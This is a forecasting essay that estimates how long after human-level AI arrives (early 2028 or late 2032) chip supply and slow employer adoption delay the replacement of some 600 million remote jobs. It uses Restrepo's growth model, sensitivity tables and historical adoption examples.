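Replacing every worker would take about 3.6 billion AI workers. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives a reason to use a lower number, because the economy can keep growing without more of some types of work. Restrepo calls a type of work a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Food, energy, logistics and science are likely examples. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed and its price stays bounded. His examples include crafts, literature, hospitality and customer support.

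Restrepo proves that AI eventually takes over all bottleneck work as compute grows, while people may keep some supplementary work permanently. If people kept a few bottleneck tasks to themselves, AI's output on the other tasks would grow with the compute stock, but theirs could not. Their work would become more and more valuable until it was worth using compute for those tasks too.

Supplementary work isn't automatically safe, though. In his model, AI takes over a task when

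wage > A × α

where α is the compute needed to do as much of the task as one person does, and A is the value of a unit of compute. Customer support may be inessential for growth, but it takes little compute, so AI could take it over early. The distinction shows that a forecaster doesn't need to count every job, without showing which jobs to leave out.

Much bottleneck work is also physical and needs robots as well as chips, so a target that depends mainly on chips should count work that people do at a computer. By a rough estimate, people could do 600 million jobs from home, about a sixth of the world's total. These jobs account for more than a sixth of wages because they pay better than average. The conversion below uses 600 million AI workers as the target.

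Not all of the chips will replace human workers. Restrepo also calculates the share of compute that an economy should spend on science in the long run:

science share = g / [β × ρ + (1 + β) × γ × g]

Here g is the growth rate of compute, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and γ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption. If compute grows 1.95-fold a year, ρ is 2% and γ is 1, the share is 49% when β is 1 and 24% when β is 3. It should be higher at first if the economy hasn't yet made the discoveries that its research resources allow. Setting aside half of the chips, as the conversion does, is therefore reasonable but not especially cautious.

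### Converting an early and a late date

The early case assumes arrival at the start of 2028, close to the forecast for TED-AI, and the late case assumes Metaculus' forecast date of October 2032. Both use the middle hardware path from the earlier comparison of investment plans, in which the compute stock grows 1.95-fold a year and could run 100 million AI workers at the start of 2032. As before, each worker needs 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

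On that path the chips could run 6.9 million AI workers at the start of 2028, a little below the TED-AI minimum, and 165 million in October 2032. After arrival, software improves threefold a year. Companies order extra hardware on the arrival date, and three years later the stock's growth rises to 2.2-fold a year. The early target comes before the extra hardware does, so the basic formula applies:

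deployment gap = ln(600 / 6.9) / (0.67 + 1.10) = 2.5 years

In the late case, ln(600 / 165) is only 1.29 and the gap is 0.7 years. Substitution therefore comes in mid-2030 or mid-2033. The table changes one assumption at a time, but the hardware rows also change how many chips companies add between now and arrival.

| Assumption | Gap if AI arrives at the start of 2028 | Gap if AI arrives in October 2032 |
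|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 2.5 years | 0.7 years |
| No software gains | 6.1 years | 1.9 years |
| Software improves 1.9-fold a year | 3.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Software improves tenfold in the first year, then threefold | 1.8 years | 0.4 years |
| Each worker needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second | 3.0 years | 1.2 years |
| Each worker needs 10¹⁵ | 1.7 years | None |
| Each worker needs 5 × 10¹³, like GPT-5 on software tasks | Under a month | None |
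| Hardware grows 1.7-fold a year | 2.8 years | 1.3 years |
| Hardware grows 2.2-fold a year | 2.3 years | 0.3 years |
| Companies order extra hardware now | 2.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Target of 100 million AI workers | 1.5 years | None |
| Target of 3.6 billion | 3.5 years | 1.7 years |

Software growth affects the gaps most. Across its range, the early gap varies by more than four years and the late gap by a year and a half. The compute needed to run each worker has the second-largest effect, and it is the only input that can eliminate the early gap. If TED-AI needed as little compute as GPT-5 uses on the software tasks GPT-5 can already do, the chips installed by 2028 would be enough for nearly all of the world's remote work. It is hard to believe that TED-AI would need so little, because a system that has only just become able to do the hardest jobs will probably need long reasoning for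 each of them.

Hardware growth barely changes the gap in the early case, since only a year of building remains before 2028. It matters more in the late case, where it compounds for almost six years. Ordering extra hardware now also makes no visible difference to the early date, because that hardware would start arriving two years after the AI.

If the slow assumptions about software, hardware growth and runtime compute needs all hold, the gap between the forecast arrival date and large-scale labor substitution is 8 years in the early case and 4.8 years in the late case. Substitution would then come at the start of 2036 or in mid-2037, respectively.

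### Why the gap isn't a constant

The compute stock keeps growing until the AI arrives, so a later system starts with more chips and the gap is shorter. Adding the 2.5-year gap calculated for a 2028 arrival to every arrival date would put the late case in April 2035, almost two years too late.

The effect is strongest when software doesn't improve. An arrival at the start of 2028 then leads to substitution in February 2034, and an arrival in October 2032 leads to substitution in September 2034. The gap of almost five years between the arrival dates shrinks to seven months because in both cases substitution has to wait for the same chips. The earlier arrival leads to earlier substitution only because companies start ordering extra hardware sooner.

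In Restrepo's terms, this is a compute-binding transition. AI could do the work, but there aren't yet enough chips, so it takes over tasks gradually, starting with the ones that need the least compute, and wages change smoothly. In an algorithm-binding transition, chips are plentiful and AI takes over each task as soon as it can do it, so wages can jump. The deployment gap exists only in the compute-binding case. Restrepo's model takes the growth of compute as given and doesn't include construction delays, so it can't be used to estimate how long the gap lasts.

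A deliberate slowdown in AI development has a similar effect on the dates. If developers paused for a year, the early system would arrive at the start of 2029. Substitution would be delayed by only about seven months if companies kept installing chips at the same pace, but by a year or more if the pause also made investors stop buying chips.

A developer that reaches the threshold early by letting a model think for longer can run fewer AI workers at first. With 100 times the runtime compute per worker, the chips of early 2028 could run only 69,000. Such a system could satisfy Metaculus' criteria, but it would fail the TED-AI definition, which requires millions of workers. If the developer never trained a larger model, reaching 600 million workers would take 5 years. Forecasters should therefore check how many AI workers a definition requires before choosing a starting workforce.

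The late case in the table may be too favorable. It assumes that an AI worker needs the same compute in 2032 as in 2028, but human-level AI may take that long to arrive because it needs a much larger model. If each worker needed five times as much compute, the late gap would rise to 1.6 years, still shorter than the early one. If human-level AI arrived as late as 2047, there would probably be no hardware gap for remote work, because the stock could run more than 2 billion AI workers by then even if it grew by only 20% a year after 2032.

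### Slow adoption

Firms, regulators and workers can also delay substitution after the chips are ready. Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1900, and they didn't supply half until about 1920. Many owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big productivity gains came after they built new factories with a motor on each machine. If AI adoption takes as long as this, or as long as the 20 years that personal computers took, the hardware lag will be a small part of the total delay.

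The usual reply is that a capable AI worker requires much less reorganization than a motor or a PC. It can read the same documents, use the same software and answer the same email as a remote worker, so a firm could bring it in like a contractor. The definition of TED-AI builds in this assumption by allowing only three months of preparation. New firms can also organize around AI from the start and take customers from older ones.

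AI companies are the best place to see how fast adoption can happen, since their staff understand the tools and face few outside rules. According to Lifland and colleagues, Anthropic's surveys of its employees imply that their coding speedup from AI rose from 1.25 times to 4 times over the seven months to April 2026. Employees may well overestimate the benefit. A METR study published in February measured a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

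Even the higher figure comes from an industry that is unusually easy to change. If a law requires a licensed doctor to sign a prescription, a better AI doesn't remove the requirement. It also may not remove the resistance and caution that led Davidson to expect deployment to take about ten years. The reply is therefore strongest for tasks such as coding, where a firm can test the result, and weakest where somebody has to be legally responsible.

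Some of what looks like slow adoption may also be AI failing at real work. If Naam is right about how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google, a firm that hasn't replaced its staff may be judging the tools correctly.

Extrapolating AI revenue gives a rough estimate of the substitution date that includes all of these delays. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031. At threefold growth a year, the rate OpenAI expects for 2027, it would take until autumn 2033. Both dates are near the converted ones, but this is weak support because every earlier industry that grew this fast eventually slowed down.

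The current shortage of chips and their rising rental price suggest that supply limits AI use more than demand does. In Restrepo's model, when compute is the limiting factor and nothing else changes, the value of a unit of compute falls as the stock grows, because the most valuable uses come first. A rising price therefore suggests that AI is learning to do new things, such as running long coding tasks, faster than suppliers can add chips.

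This shortage could occur even if most firms adopt AI slowly. The 6.9 million AI workers that chips could run in early 2028 equal about 1% of the 600 million remote jobs, so a few eager employers could use all of that capacity. Slow adoption would limit AI use only once the compute stock was much larger.

### Combining the two delays

At any moment, the number of AI workers doing jobs is the smaller of the number the chips can run and the number of jobs employers are ready to hand over. Suppose AI arrives at the start of 2028 and employers become ready to hand over another 60 million jobs each year, finishing in ten years. The table shows the result under the starting assumptions.

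| Years after arrival | AI workers the chips can run | Jobs that employers are ready to hand over | AI workers doing jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 million | 30 million | 17 million |
| 1 | 40 million | 60 million | 40 million |
| 1.5 | 98 million | 90 million | 90 million |
| 2 | 237 million | 120 million | 120 million |
| 3 | 1.4 billion | 180 million | 180 million |

If the hardware buildout takes 2.5 years and employers need ten years to adapt, large-scale substitution takes ten years rather than 12.5, because the two delays overlap. Chips limit substitution for about the first 17 months, and employers limit it after that. Without software gains, chips would be the limit for more than five years, but substitution would still take ten. If employers needed only two years, substitution would take 2.5 years because of the hardware.

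When both delays are uncertain, the average wait is longer than the average of either delay, because substitution has to wait for the longer one. The same was true of a site waiting for both chips and power. If each delay is equally likely to be one year or four, and the two are independent, each averages 2.5 years but substitution takes 3.25 years on average.

Part of the adoption delay may also start only once the hardware is in place, because most employers have little reason to reorganize around AI workers while they are scarce and expensive. If employers began reorganizing only when there were enough chips to run 100 million AI workers, a year and a half after the early arrival, and then took five years, substitution would take 6.5 years from that arrival. Slow adoption can also delay the hardware, because weak sales give companies less money and less reason to build.

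Firms can shorten the adoption delay by reorganizing around the AI agents they already have, just as cloud companies shorten the hardware delay by building early. If adoption takes three to ten years from arrival and overlaps fully with construction, AI that arrives at the start of 2028 reaches 600 million jobs' worth of work sometime between the start of 2031 and the start of 2038. For arrival in October 2032, the range is late 2035 to late 2042. Under the starting assumptions, there are enough chips by every date in both ranges. For the 2028 arrival, a chip shortage would push the date back if firms adopted AI in three years and software improved more slowly than about twofold a year.
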